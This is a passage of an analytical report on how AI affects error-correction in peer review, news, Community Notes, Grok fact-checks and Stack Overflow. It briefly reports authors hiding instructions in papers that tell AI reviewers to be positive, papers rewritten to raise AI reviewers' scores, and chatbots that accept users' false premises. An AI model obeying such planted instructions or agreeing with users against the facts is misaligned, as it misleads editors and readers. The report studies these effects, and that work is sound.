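Even the remaining gap could arise without favouritism. Using one human review of each paper as a measure of its quality, Sharma and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviews scored weak papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but strong papers hardly any higher. AI-assisted papers were also more often weak. Suppose AI-assisted reviews add 0.5 points to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones, and 60% of AI-assisted papers are weak but only 40% of human ones. The average increase is then 0.3 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.2 for human ones, a gap of 0.1 without any preference for AI writing. The within-paper comparison found no significant favouritism among papers of similar quality, although each group contained at most 173 AI-assisted papers, too few to rule out a small preference.

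AI is much more lenient when it reviews without a human. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review several hundred papers from 2025 by itself. It scored human-written ICLR papers 1.6 points higher than human reviewers did, and AI-assisted ones 2.2 points higher. Nearly all its scores were 6 or 7, whatever the paper's quality, so they were almost useless for telling good work from bad. Reviewers who use AI must be either lowering its scores or forming their own opinions and using AI to write them up.

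Newer models vary in how leniently they score weak papers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested three of them on 300 ICLR papers. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the human reviewers each gave a median score of 4 to papers that the conference had rejected, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a median of 6. Human reviewers scored the papers chosen for talks, the conference's highest honour, significantly higher than ordinary accepted papers, but none of the models did. Excessive leniency is thus a fault of particular models that some developers have largely fixed, while recognising outstanding work seems to be harder.

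Emi suggests that sycophancy might explain the high scores. But the person using the chatbot is the referee, and a chatbot that flattered referees would support a harsh verdict as readily as a kind one. Some people in the ICML survey described reviewers misusing AI to justify recommendations they had already settled on. This is AI validation in the strict sense, which doesn't include generosity toward an author who isn't using the chatbot.

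GPT-4o's decisions as an area chair are also evidence against a general tendency to please authors. At ICLR, an area chair is a senior researcher who reads each paper's reviews and recommends a decision. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o this job for 230 papers, it accepted 44, while the real chairs had accepted 107. Among human chairs, however, using AI was associated with more acceptances. Given the same reviewer scores, a paper with a 50% chance of acceptance when its chair didn't use AI had about a 55% chance when the chair did. AI may not have changed the chairs' decisions, since they may use it more often to write up acceptances.

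### Reviews that repeat each other

Baumann and colleagues tested for a "hivemind effect," in which AI reviews are too much alike. They converted reviews into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and wording, then measured how close the lists were. At ICLR 2026, pairs of fully AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for other reviews, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. If you picked one pair from each group at random, the AI pair would be more similar about 58% of the time.

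Baumann and colleagues found a much larger effect in a simulation in which AI agents reviewed 60 papers. The AI reviews of a given paper had a similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews of the same papers, a difference of 1.47 standard deviations. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in reviews of more than a fifth of the papers. Reviewers at the actual conference presumably used various models and prompts and added their own thoughts, which would help explain the smaller effect there.

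Two reviews can use similar wording without finding the same flaws, so Gusev had an AI model list every criticism in each review and match those that described the same problem in the same part of the paper. He measured overlap as the number of shared problems divided by the number of problems in the shorter list. If one referee raises eight problems, another raises five, and they share one, the overlap is 20%.

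At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 conference, whose reviews came out in late 2026. It also rose in the latest rounds at ICML and NeurIPS, and in some medical and general science journals. The next table shows what the ICLR change meant for a paper with three reviews.

| Average number of problems | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by each review | 7.20 | 7.31 |
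| Shared by each pair of reviews | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| Different problems raised by all three | 19.92 | 18.98 |
| Added by the third review | 6.12 | 5.46 |

Overlap between the referees' reports nearly doubled, but from a low level, so the number of different problems reported to authors and editors fell by only about 5%. The third referee's contribution fell by 11%.

AI probably accounts for part of the change. In 2026 and 2027, two reviews flagged by MELD overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. To check whether a shared AI style merely made the criticisms easier to match, Gusev had an AI rewrite old human reviews without changing their content. This raised overlap by less than one percentage point, so style explains little of the difference. Among reviews written before ChatGPT, those with relatively high detector scores didn't consistently overlap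 more, which suggests that the detector is not just picking out people who make common criticisms.

However, overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have asked an AI for ideas and then written the review themselves, which a detector of AI wording would miss. Gusev's comparison also covers only two years and relies on AI models to match the criticisms. With other models, the overlap changed in the same direction, but its level was different.

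An editor should take a flaw more seriously if two referees found it independently, but their agreement counts for much less if both got it from the same AI model.

### Whether AI reviews are better

The strongest case for AI reviewers comes from King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review academics' work before submission. The experts' reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality.

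Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the manuscript and the same instructions as the human experts, and once with specially written instructions and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, compared the AI and human reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews were rated better on every criterion by wide margins. They invented no sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

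AI judges may prefer AI prose, so King and Worthington also had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. They acknowledge that they did not test the larger questions of whether the reviews led to better papers and what would happen collectively if journals switched to AI.

Earlier comparisons that King and Worthington cite gave mixed results. For 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written preferred the AI ones on five of seven criteria. These studies used different models and asked for different things, so they don't directly contradict one another.

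In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the bioinformatician Heng Li (2026) raises several objections to King and Worthington's study. He argues that AI models think alike, so one is a poor judge of another, and that an editor who hasn't read the paper as closely as its authors or referees can't tell whether a review is scientifically deep. A long-winded review does no harm as an optional second opinion, he says, but authors normally have to answer every comment. Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 points on a paper, and he imagines the authors having to rebut them one by one. He also says that no study has tested AI reviews in a realistic review cycle.

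The objection about judges has some merit, but checking claims against the manuscript depends less on taste than choosing a favourite review does, and the AI also did better on that check. The point about workload is harder to answer. Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT-5's reviews of ICLR papers averaged about 3,400 words and typically contained 36 separate concerns, while human reviews averaged about 450 words and typically contained 11. GPT-5 raised more of the problems that human reviewers had found than another human did, but this advantage largely disappeared when the comparison counted the same number of concerns from each review. The AI's longer list does include more of these problems, but someone has to work out which items matter.

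As a trial, AAAI's 2026 conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, alongside at least two human reviews. The system examined every paper in several stages, ran code to check calculations, and criticised its own draft review. It finished all the papers in under a day, for less than $1 each.

Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, most strongly for identifying technical errors, but thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found something a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews came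 from the AI, so some may have judged the idea of AI reviewing more than the reviews themselves.

AI can also critique reviews instead of papers. In a randomised study at ICLR 2025, an AI gave referees feedback on their drafts, and 27% of those who received it revised their reviews. Kim and colleagues report that evaluators who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. Even Li, who wants journals to keep human reviews free of AI influence, suggests they consider this kind of feedback.

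### An experiment on real decisions

At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues tested how rules on reviewers' use of AI affect decisions. One policy banned reviewers from using AI. The other let them use it to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to find strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. Authors could require the ban for their papers. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly assigned 10% to the ban.

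The outcomes were almost identical. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the ban and 26.5% of the rest, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of six. Reviews of papers under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated those reviews very slightly higher, possibly because they were longer.

Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned willing reviewers to one of two policies and compared the two groups' reviews of 940 papers. Scores for the same paper differed by an average of 0.002 points, with a margin of error of about 0.07.

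Reviewers broke both sets of rules, which makes the result harder to interpret. While 22.5% used AI despite the ban, 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to a prohibited use, such as asking the AI for criticisms. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, the classifier found AI text in about 65% of reviews where the rules allowed some AI and 52% where they banned it. If the policy changed the behaviour of only 13 in every 100 reviewers, using AI could shift a score by about half a point and the experiment might not detect it. The survey suggests a much bigger difference, since 91.5% used AI under the permissive policy. If that is closer to the truth, any average effect on scores is at most about 0.1 points.

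The experiment is good evidence that allowing referees limited AI help with reading and writing did not change which papers ICML accepted. It doesn't show that fully AI-generated reviews are harmless, because neither policy allowed them. It also couldn't show whether referees caught more errors with AI help, since nobody knew how many errors the papers contained.

### Planted errors and polished papers

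Researchers can avoid that problem by planting errors. Biswas and colleagues used an AI to insert 783 errors into published papers, one at a time. The AAAI system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for the same kind of AI given a single simple instruction. It caught 76% of the errors in mathematics and method, but only 45% of the errors in claims about a paper's importance. An intermediate stage of the system had found 53% of the errors about importance, so the system dropped some objections before the final report. The study did not test human referees, and AI models both planted the errors and judged whether each review had found them.

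These errors were accidental, but an author may also try to influence the reviewer. Some scientists have hidden instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to be positive. ICML's trap exploited the same weakness, since it worked only on models that followed hidden instructions.

Baumann and colleagues showed that authors can get higher scores from AI reviewers without hiding anything. Without running new experiments, they gave an AI the text of a paper and an AI review of it and asked for a rewrite, which cost about 25 cents. Across 60 papers and 24 combinations of models and instructions, AI reviewers scored the rewrites an average of 0.45 points higher out of ten. The rewrites mostly changed the style, adding cautious words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust", and made the papers more alike. The more substantial changes were mostly interpretations that the results didn't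 support.

Baumann and colleagues argue that a trick that works on one person may fail on another, whereas a single rewriting method raised scores from several AI models. They didn't test whether the same rewrites would impress human referees, who can also be swayed by confident prose. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that inflated reviews could shift editors' recommendations from rejection towards acceptance.

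### Better reviews, weaker review

King and Worthington compared one AI review with one human review, so their result can't show whether a paper's three referees would together catch fewer errors if they all consulted the same model.

So far the loss of variety at ICLR is small enough to reverse. At the 2027 rate of repetition, each referee would have to raise about 7.7 problems instead of 7.3 for three reviews to cover as many different problems as in 2026. AI would close that gap if it helped referees find 5% more real problems. But those extra problems would not compensate for a fatal flaw that all the popular models miss, even though Gusev's tally counts that flaw as only one problem.

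The effect depends largely on whether AI adds to the human reviews or replaces them. AAAI kept its human referees and labelled the AI's report, so the editor knew which opinion came from a machine. When referees secretly submit AI text, three seemingly independent reviews may amount to something closer to one. Even when the AI's report is labelled, referees might read less carefully because they know that an AI will check the paper. Only 14% of AAAI's committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation, but the pilot didn't measure how hard they worked.

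AI has probably made it easier to notice errors but harder to weigh objections. Three referees who each raise 11 concerns give an editor at most 33, while three AI reviews as long as GPT-5's would give her over 100. Respondents at AAAI complained that the AI was poor at judging a paper's importance, which is the skill an editor needs to sort such a list.

Validation seems to explain only a small part of these changes. Franker chatbots might lower AI-assisted scores by roughly a quarter of a point out of ten, but they would not reduce referees' workload. ICML reviewers who admitted to inappropriate AI use often blamed that workload, so the large number of papers is one reason AI is replacing human effort.

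Flattery may do more damage before a paper reaches a referee. Emi expects most authors to ask an AI for a review before they submit, but none of these studies measured how often a chatbot wrongly tells authors their paper is ready.

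## News, fact-checking and public forums

Journalists, fact-checkers and volunteers on question-and-answer sites check claims in public, unlike most peer reviewers, so readers who know better can correct their mistakes. Chatbots now do some of this checking. They may do it badly because they agree too readily with the user, or well enough that people stop visiting, funding or contributing to the organizations and sites that did it before.

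### How many people get news from AI

Ten percent of people across the countries surveyed in 2026 use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of people call AI their main source of news.

The use of AI for news is growing unevenly, and estimates of how common it is differ. Press Gazette points out that in the same survey, the share of people using AI for news did not rise in the UK or the US. But Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that one in five Britons use AI to access news (Ponsford, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, 2026). The two surveys probably asked different questions. Exposure to AI summaries in search results is even harder to measure, because people see them without choosing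 to.

Some uses of chatbots for news could help readers catch errors. Among people who get news from chatbots, 42% ask follow-up questions and 33% ask how reliable a source is. The Reuters Institute found that chatbot users are also more likely than non-users to trust news from chatbots (44% compared with 17%).

### From fewer visits to fewer investigations

Publishers fear that people who get an answer from AI won't visit the site that did the reporting. In the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. But only 9% of respondents in those countries use chatbots for news, so the 4% amounts to somewhat under half of those users. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) gives a lower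 figure, with one in four ChatGPT users saying they click on links. People may also misremember or exaggerate how often they click.

Suppose, for illustration, that the 1% who rely mainly on AI stopped visiting news sites and the other 9% made a fifth fewer visits. If everyone had previously visited equally often, publishers would lose 2.8% of their visits. The actual loss would be larger, because chatbots are most popular with people who read a lot of news. Summaries in search results could reduce visits more than chatbots do, since many more people reach news sites through search. Google limits this effect by not showing its summaries for some breaking-news searches.

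Fewer visits would harm collective error-correction only if several other things followed.

| Step | What the surveys show |
|---|---|
| People get news from AI | Measured, with different results depending on the question |
| They visit news sites less | Partly measured, from people's own reports of what they click |
| Publishers earn less | Assumed |
| Editors cut investigative reporting | Assumed |
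| Errors and wrongdoing stay hidden for longer | Assumed |

Server logs could settle the second step, and publishers' accounts could settle the third. Even then, the effect of AI would be hard to isolate, because the shift towards getting news from social media and video platforms began long before chatbots. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that 54% of people now get news from those platforms and 51% from news organisations' own sites and apps.

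The fourth step is also uncertain. Investigations can take months and attract few readers, so a publisher short of money might cut them first. But chatbots compete most directly with routine news that many outlets report, which gives publishers a reason to protect work that nobody else has. The Reuters Institute advises publishers to invest in deeper reporting that AI can't easily copy. The financial risk will also vary, because a publicly funded broadcaster loses less money than a newspaper funded by advertising when people stop clicking through to its site.

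A blunt chatbot that summarised the news accurately would divert at least as many visits from publishers' sites as an agreeable one, so this pressure does not depend on flattery.

### How accurately chatbots report the news

The best-known test is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public-service broadcasters. According to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, 45% of the assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. The headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* overstates this result, because the most common problem was sourcing. Serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. Google's Gemini did worst, with significant problems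 in 76% of its answers.

Results had improved somewhat since the BBC's first test earlier in 2025. The EBU said it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The assistants have changed a great deal since those figures came out.

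A more recent test found higher accuracy on a narrower task. Over two weeks in February, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly, GPT-5 answered 85%, and the older GPT-4o mini 69%. Accuracy fell by about 16 to 17% on average when the chatbots had no options to choose from. BBC stories are unusually easy to find online, so the results probably overstate the chatbots' accuracy.

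Most mistakes happened because the chatbots found the wrong source or none. When a chatbot found the right article, it nearly always found the right answer in it. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other services. When answering Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. AI news is therefore less reliable where it draws less on local journalism.

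Suzgun and colleagues also tested something closer to sycophancy by slightly altering the facts in their questions. Such a question might ask why a minister resigned when the minister had not resigned. Models that had answered 88–96% of normal questions correctly scored only 19–70% on the altered ones, and the most easily misled model accepted the false premise 64% of the time. But a chatbot may accept a false premise because it failed to find the right article, rather than out of deference to the user. The model that scored best on the altered questions spotted only 59% of the false premises and did well because it searched better, so developers could reduce this kind of error without changing how agreeable a chatbot is.

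NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims then spreading online and found that the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. The British charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found many reliable answers, and none of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind its more sensitive civic questions. But they sometimes presented old rules as current, or rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between the two results, because NewsGuard selects claims likely to cause trouble.

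Another of the charity's tests, Full Fact (2026), is more worrying for error-correction. Several models repeated misinformation about fake images and false claims even after Full Fact had published articles about them. Someone had noticed the errors and objected publicly, but the corrections didn't reach the people asking a chatbot.

### How Community Notes chooses its notes

Social media platforms rely less on professional fact-checkers than they once did. Elon Musk laid off many of the staff responsible for fact-checking at Twitter, now X, after buying it in 2022, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Meta has ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. Both companies now rely on volunteers who write short notes to appear under misleading posts. X's version, Community Notes, is the best documented because the company publishes the notes, ratings and code.

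Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide, so X uses what it calls a bridging algorithm. In its basic form, the algorithm predicts the rating that a person gives a note as

average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

The algorithm estimates these quantities from past ratings. It receives no information about who is left-wing or right-wing, but the viewpoint it finds closely matches political ideology. If one side likes a note and the other doesn't, the algorithm attributes the difference to slant, and only the remaining helpfulness counts towards publication.

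Suppose 80% of raters lean left and 20% lean right. One note appeals to 90% of the left and 10% of the right, so 74% of all raters find it helpful. Another appeals to 70% of each side. The first would win a majority vote, but the algorithm in effect gives both sides equal weight, so the first note gets 50% and the second wins with 70%.

A note also needs enough ratings, because the algorithm pulls the helpfulness scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that a note can have dozens of mostly positive ratings and still stay hidden if they come mainly from one side. This rule protects readers from partisan corrections, but it can also hide an accurate note about a claim that one side badly wants to believe.

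### When AI began to write the notes

In September 2025 X began letting AI systems write Community Notes, which people still rated. In an early count reported by CJR, eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of publicly visible notes each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of them, according to the news site Indicator. In June X's own AI program, Community Writer, alone wrote 52%, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes for the company that runs X.

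Raters seem to like the AI notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI note writer and ran it on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all found the AI notes helpful more often than the human notes, though the difference was smallest among right-leaning raters.

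Even so, X published only 13% of these AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI writer got access to posts only after enough users flagged them, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18).

R Street compared all notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found the opposite gap in publication, with 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes becoming visible. But it compared notes on different posts. For example, human volunteers write many notes about cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers rarely cover.

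The AI notes have increased the number of corrections. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the daily number of visible notes rose by 86%. Miller and colleagues say the AI notes add to human work, and point out that 42% of posts with a visible note in June had no human proposal. They take this to mean that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. It could equally mean that AI took over work that volunteers would have done a few hours later.

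The company's own figures suggest that AI notes replaced some human ones. The total number of visible notes grew by 86% in a year. If AI still wrote at least 52% of them in September, people wrote at most 48%, and the number of visible human notes would have fallen by at least a tenth. R Street found no fall in the number of notes people wrote up to March 2026, so the fall may have come later, or people may have kept writing while fewer of their notes became visible. Volunteers were also leaving for other reasons. Indicator reports that the number of people writing notes worldwide had already shrunk in 2025.

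### Training a fact-checker on approval

The Community Writer learns from approval, as chatbots do. One model predicts which posts are likely to receive a note that raters find helpful. Two others draft notes, and X trained one of them on what raters had liked before. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. Once a note is up for rating, the program checks its ratings every minute and may delete it after as few as three.

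This training differs from the kind that produces sycophancy because the people giving approval usually disagree with one another. A note that flatters the left will lose support from the right, so telling each group what it wants to hear doesn't work. The program can still succeed by avoiding subjects on which the truth divides people. X's rules strengthen that incentive by letting AI writers with higher hit rates (the share of their notes that succeed minus the share that raters reject) submit more notes. In general, a writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% may submit 500.

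Miller and colleagues measured how helpful raters found the notes, but did not check whether the notes were accurate. An earlier study they cite found that 97% of a sample of human-written notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Researchers could test the AI-written notes by giving independent experts a random sample of those published, rejected and deleted. If the deleted notes were often accurate and politically awkward, the program would be losing valid corrections to gain approval.

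Relying on one program also creates a risk of correlated errors. Thousands of volunteers make different mistakes and overlook different posts, but if the Community Writer misunderstands a subject, it could repeat the mistake in half of all visible notes. Human raters remain an independent check, provided they don't ask the same AI whether the note is right.

### Asking Grok

Users of X can also reply to a post with "@grok is this true?", and X's chatbot answers in public, usually within a minute or so. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. After removing replies and deleted posts, they compared how Grok and Community Notes had handled 29,294 posts that users had questioned. Only 3.3% of the posts had a visible note when they checked months later. When a note appeared, it typically came 7.3 hours after the first question to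 Grok.

Among posts that Grok called either true or false, it judged 51.4% to be true. If Grok is right, people doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. Fact-checkers do little to help people who doubt accurate posts. Wack and Warren calculate that 39 professional organisations rated claims true in only 8% of their verdicts, and under X's rules, a note that confirms a post cannot appear. In these cases, AI validation can itself correct an error by confirming an accurate claim that someone doubted.

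A chatbot's rate of agreement with professional fact-checkers is hard to interpret. Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). But fact-checkers who disagree can compare their reasons and find a mistake, whereas millions of users get their answers from the same chatbot.

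The professionals' task also affects the result. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models tried to match the fact-checking site PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. The models had to choose among six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", so an answer could be roughly right and still count as wrong. Giving them selected evidence improved their answers.

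Much of that evidence comes from people. R Street found that AI notes often cite news agencies, the BBC and fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that, during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok sometimes missed manipulated images but at other times gave accurate answers citing professional fact-checkers, including Factnameh. If those organisations lost their funding because AI seemed to have replaced them, AI checks would probably get worse.

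### Whether people accept the answer

An earlier version of *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault and colleagues, examined about 1.67 million requests to Grok and Perplexity, two AI systems that answer questions on X. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. Members of both parties asked about Republicans' posts more often than Democrats' posts, and both systems rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often. Grok's ratings therefore don't simply favor the party that uses it most.

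The study also included an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which AI fact-checks changed participants' beliefs about as much as professional ones had in earlier research. Knowing that a check came from Grok made Republicans and Democrats respond differently, but knowing that it came from Perplexity did not.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested more directly whether people accept a fact-check from the other political side. They built left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots that drew on different news outlets, and 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines before and after checking them with the chatbots. A correct verdict moved participants' trust in the right direction even when the chatbot's politics opposed theirs. The main exception was true headlines from the other side, in which people gained less trust when a chatbot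 from that side confirmed them.

Participants also followed the chatbots' wrong answers, and changed their trust when the answer was inconclusive. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) had already found that AI checks can leave people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. People in these experiments trusted the machine too much, and they would have to overcome that even if it never flattered them.

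Accepting a verdict on a headline is easier than accepting one on a personal belief. The debunking experiments with conspiracy theorists show that AI can change beliefs people have held for years, but the researchers arranged those conversations. On X, people mostly question what others have posted. Wack and Warren's AI classifier labeled about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or containing no question, and some users call on Grok to mock the poster. Mercier and Sperber's theory that people examine others' arguments more strictly than their own would predict this pattern. Wack and Warren could not see whether people who had doubted an accurate post changed their minds when Grok confirmed it.

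Still, these requests help other people more than a private chat would. Grok answers in public, where the original poster and any other reader can dispute what it says, although most answers reach small audiences. X also treats the requests as a sign that a post may be misleading and uses them to choose posts for AI writers to examine, so one user's doubt can lead to a public correction.

### From public answers to private ones

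Most questions to chatbots leave no public trace. The clearest evidence of how this affects forums comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi describe a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who estimated that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Activity has continued to fall since then.

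Activity on a website can fall for many reasons, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with forums that ChatGPT should have affected less. These included Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Suppose Stack Overflow fell from 100 questions to 70 while the other forums fell from 100 to 95. Without ChatGPT, Stack Overflow would presumably have fallen to 95, so ChatGPT's effect is the drop from 95 to 70, or about 26%.

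This method controls for causes that affect all the forums alike, such as a seasonal lull, but not for those that affected only Stack Overflow's users in the same months, such as layoffs at American software companies. On the other hand, some Russian and Chinese programmers found ways to use ChatGPT, which would make the estimate too low. The comparison also becomes less useful over time because chatbots are now very good at mathematics and widely available in Chinese, so few forums remain unaffected by AI.

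The early evidence doesn't clearly show that chatbots took over only the easy questions, which would have left the forum smaller but more valuable, with its experts free to work on hard problems. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the votes posts received, and experienced users cut back on posting about as much as beginners did. But votes are a poor measure of difficulty, and chatbots can now answer much harder questions than they could then.

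Some of this work may simply have moved into private chats and company documents. That would still be a loss for error-correction, even if people figure out as much as before.

If each reader has a 1% chance of recognising that an answer is wrong, and 500 people read it on a public forum, the chance that at least one spots the mistake is over 99%. That person can post a correction, which everyone who comes later will see. If a chatbot privately gives the same wrong answer to 500 people, about five will notice, but each can correct only their own copy, and the rest never hear about it. The developer could fix the error for everyone, but only if it learns of the five complaints and takes them seriously.

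Programming may be one of the less harmful cases, because programmers often discover a wrong answer when their code doesn't work. A tenant who gets a wrong answer about an eviction notice doesn't find out until it is too late. Private answers also have advantages, since chatbots reply in seconds and people can ask questions that would embarrass them in public. A forum loses nothing when someone asks a chatbot a question they would never have posted.

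Chatbots' agreeableness matters more for the quality of the answers programmers get than for the fall in Stack Overflow activity. Volunteers on the site often tell people that they are asking the wrong question or that their whole approach is unsafe. A chatbot that accepts the user's plan may supply working code for a bad idea. Some people may prefer chatbots because strangers on the forum were rude to them. But a chatbot as blunt as those strangers would still answer immediately, based on the user's own code, so most programmers would probably have little reason to return to the forum.

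Less flattery therefore wouldn't restore correction by strangers, but publishing some of the chatbots' answers might. A chatbot could offer to remove personal details from a useful exchange and post it on a forum, where other people could correct it. The user would still get an immediate answer, and the next person with the same question would benefit from any corrections.

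## From short studies to decades: what history can show

Nobody has followed chatbot users for decades, and the experiments described so far tracked people for a few months at most. Arithmetic can show how quickly a long decline would become visible. History includes cases where leaders heard too much flattery, communities lost a watchdog, a state silenced critics, or an earlier technology caused similar alarm.

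### How a serious decline could look minor

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a society adopts 100 new errors a year and corrects a fraction r of its existing errors each year. The number of errors stops changing when corrections equal new errors, so it settles at 100/r. If r is 10%, that is 1,000 errors, and the average error lasts ten years.

Now suppose people become less willing to listen to objections, and r falls to 7%. The stock will eventually settle at about 1,429 errors, a rise of 43%, but it will take a long time to get there. After t years it will be

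1,429 − 429e^(−0.07t).

| Years since r fell | Errors in stock | Increase | Corrections per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 70 |
| 1 | 1,029 | 3% | 72 |
| 5 | 1,127 | 13% | 79 |
| 10 | 1,216 | 22% | 85 |
| 20 | 1,323 | 32% | 93 |
| 33 | 1,386 | 39% | 97 |

After five years, less than a third of the damage has appeared, and it takes about 33 years for 90% of it to appear. The number of corrections is even more misleading, because it seems to recover while the stock of errors is still growing. It drops at once from 100 a year to 70, then climbs back towards 100 because there are more errors to find.

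But a 13% rise in five years doesn't prove that a serious decline has begun. If r then went back to 10%, the stock would gradually return to 1,000. The true number of errors also may not have risen. If people knew about 40% of existing errors and better tools raised this to 45%, the number of known errors would grow by about 13%. AI systems that check old scientific papers could easily have this effect.

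The delay also depends on how quickly people normally correct errors. If r fell from 50% to 35%, the stock would still eventually rise by 43%, but 90% of the rise would come within seven years. A general decline in r should therefore show up earlier in daily news than in textbooks. The model doesn't show whether AI changes r, but comparable past cases offer some clues.

### Executives surrounded by flatterers

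Chief executives had agreeable advisers long before chatbots. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) studied 451 chief executives of US companies with sales of over $100 million. In a 2001 survey, their fellow managers and directors were asked how often they had exaggerated a compliment to the executive or claimed to agree more than they did. On average, each reported overpraising the executive's insight into strategy three or four times in the past year.

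The researchers measured overconfidence by comparing each executive's rating of their own judgment with their colleagues' ratings of it. Executives who received more flattery were more overconfident. When their companies fell behind competitors, the overconfident executives changed strategy less, and the companies tended to keep doing badly. At poorly performing companies, one standard deviation more flattery raised an executive's likelihood of dismissal by 64%, so a 10% risk, for example, would become about 16%.

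Park and colleagues found no link between flattery and how often people told executives about problems such as poor results or new competitors. Flattered executives heard the bad news but seem to have given it too little weight. In the chatbot experiments, by contrast, one-sided facts changed minds more than praise did. Praise may matter more when it comes from respected people over several years. Favourable press coverage had no separate effect once the researchers accounted for colleagues' flattery, possibly because executives care less about what journalists think of their strategy. A chatbot's praise could resemble either colleagues' flattery or press coverage.

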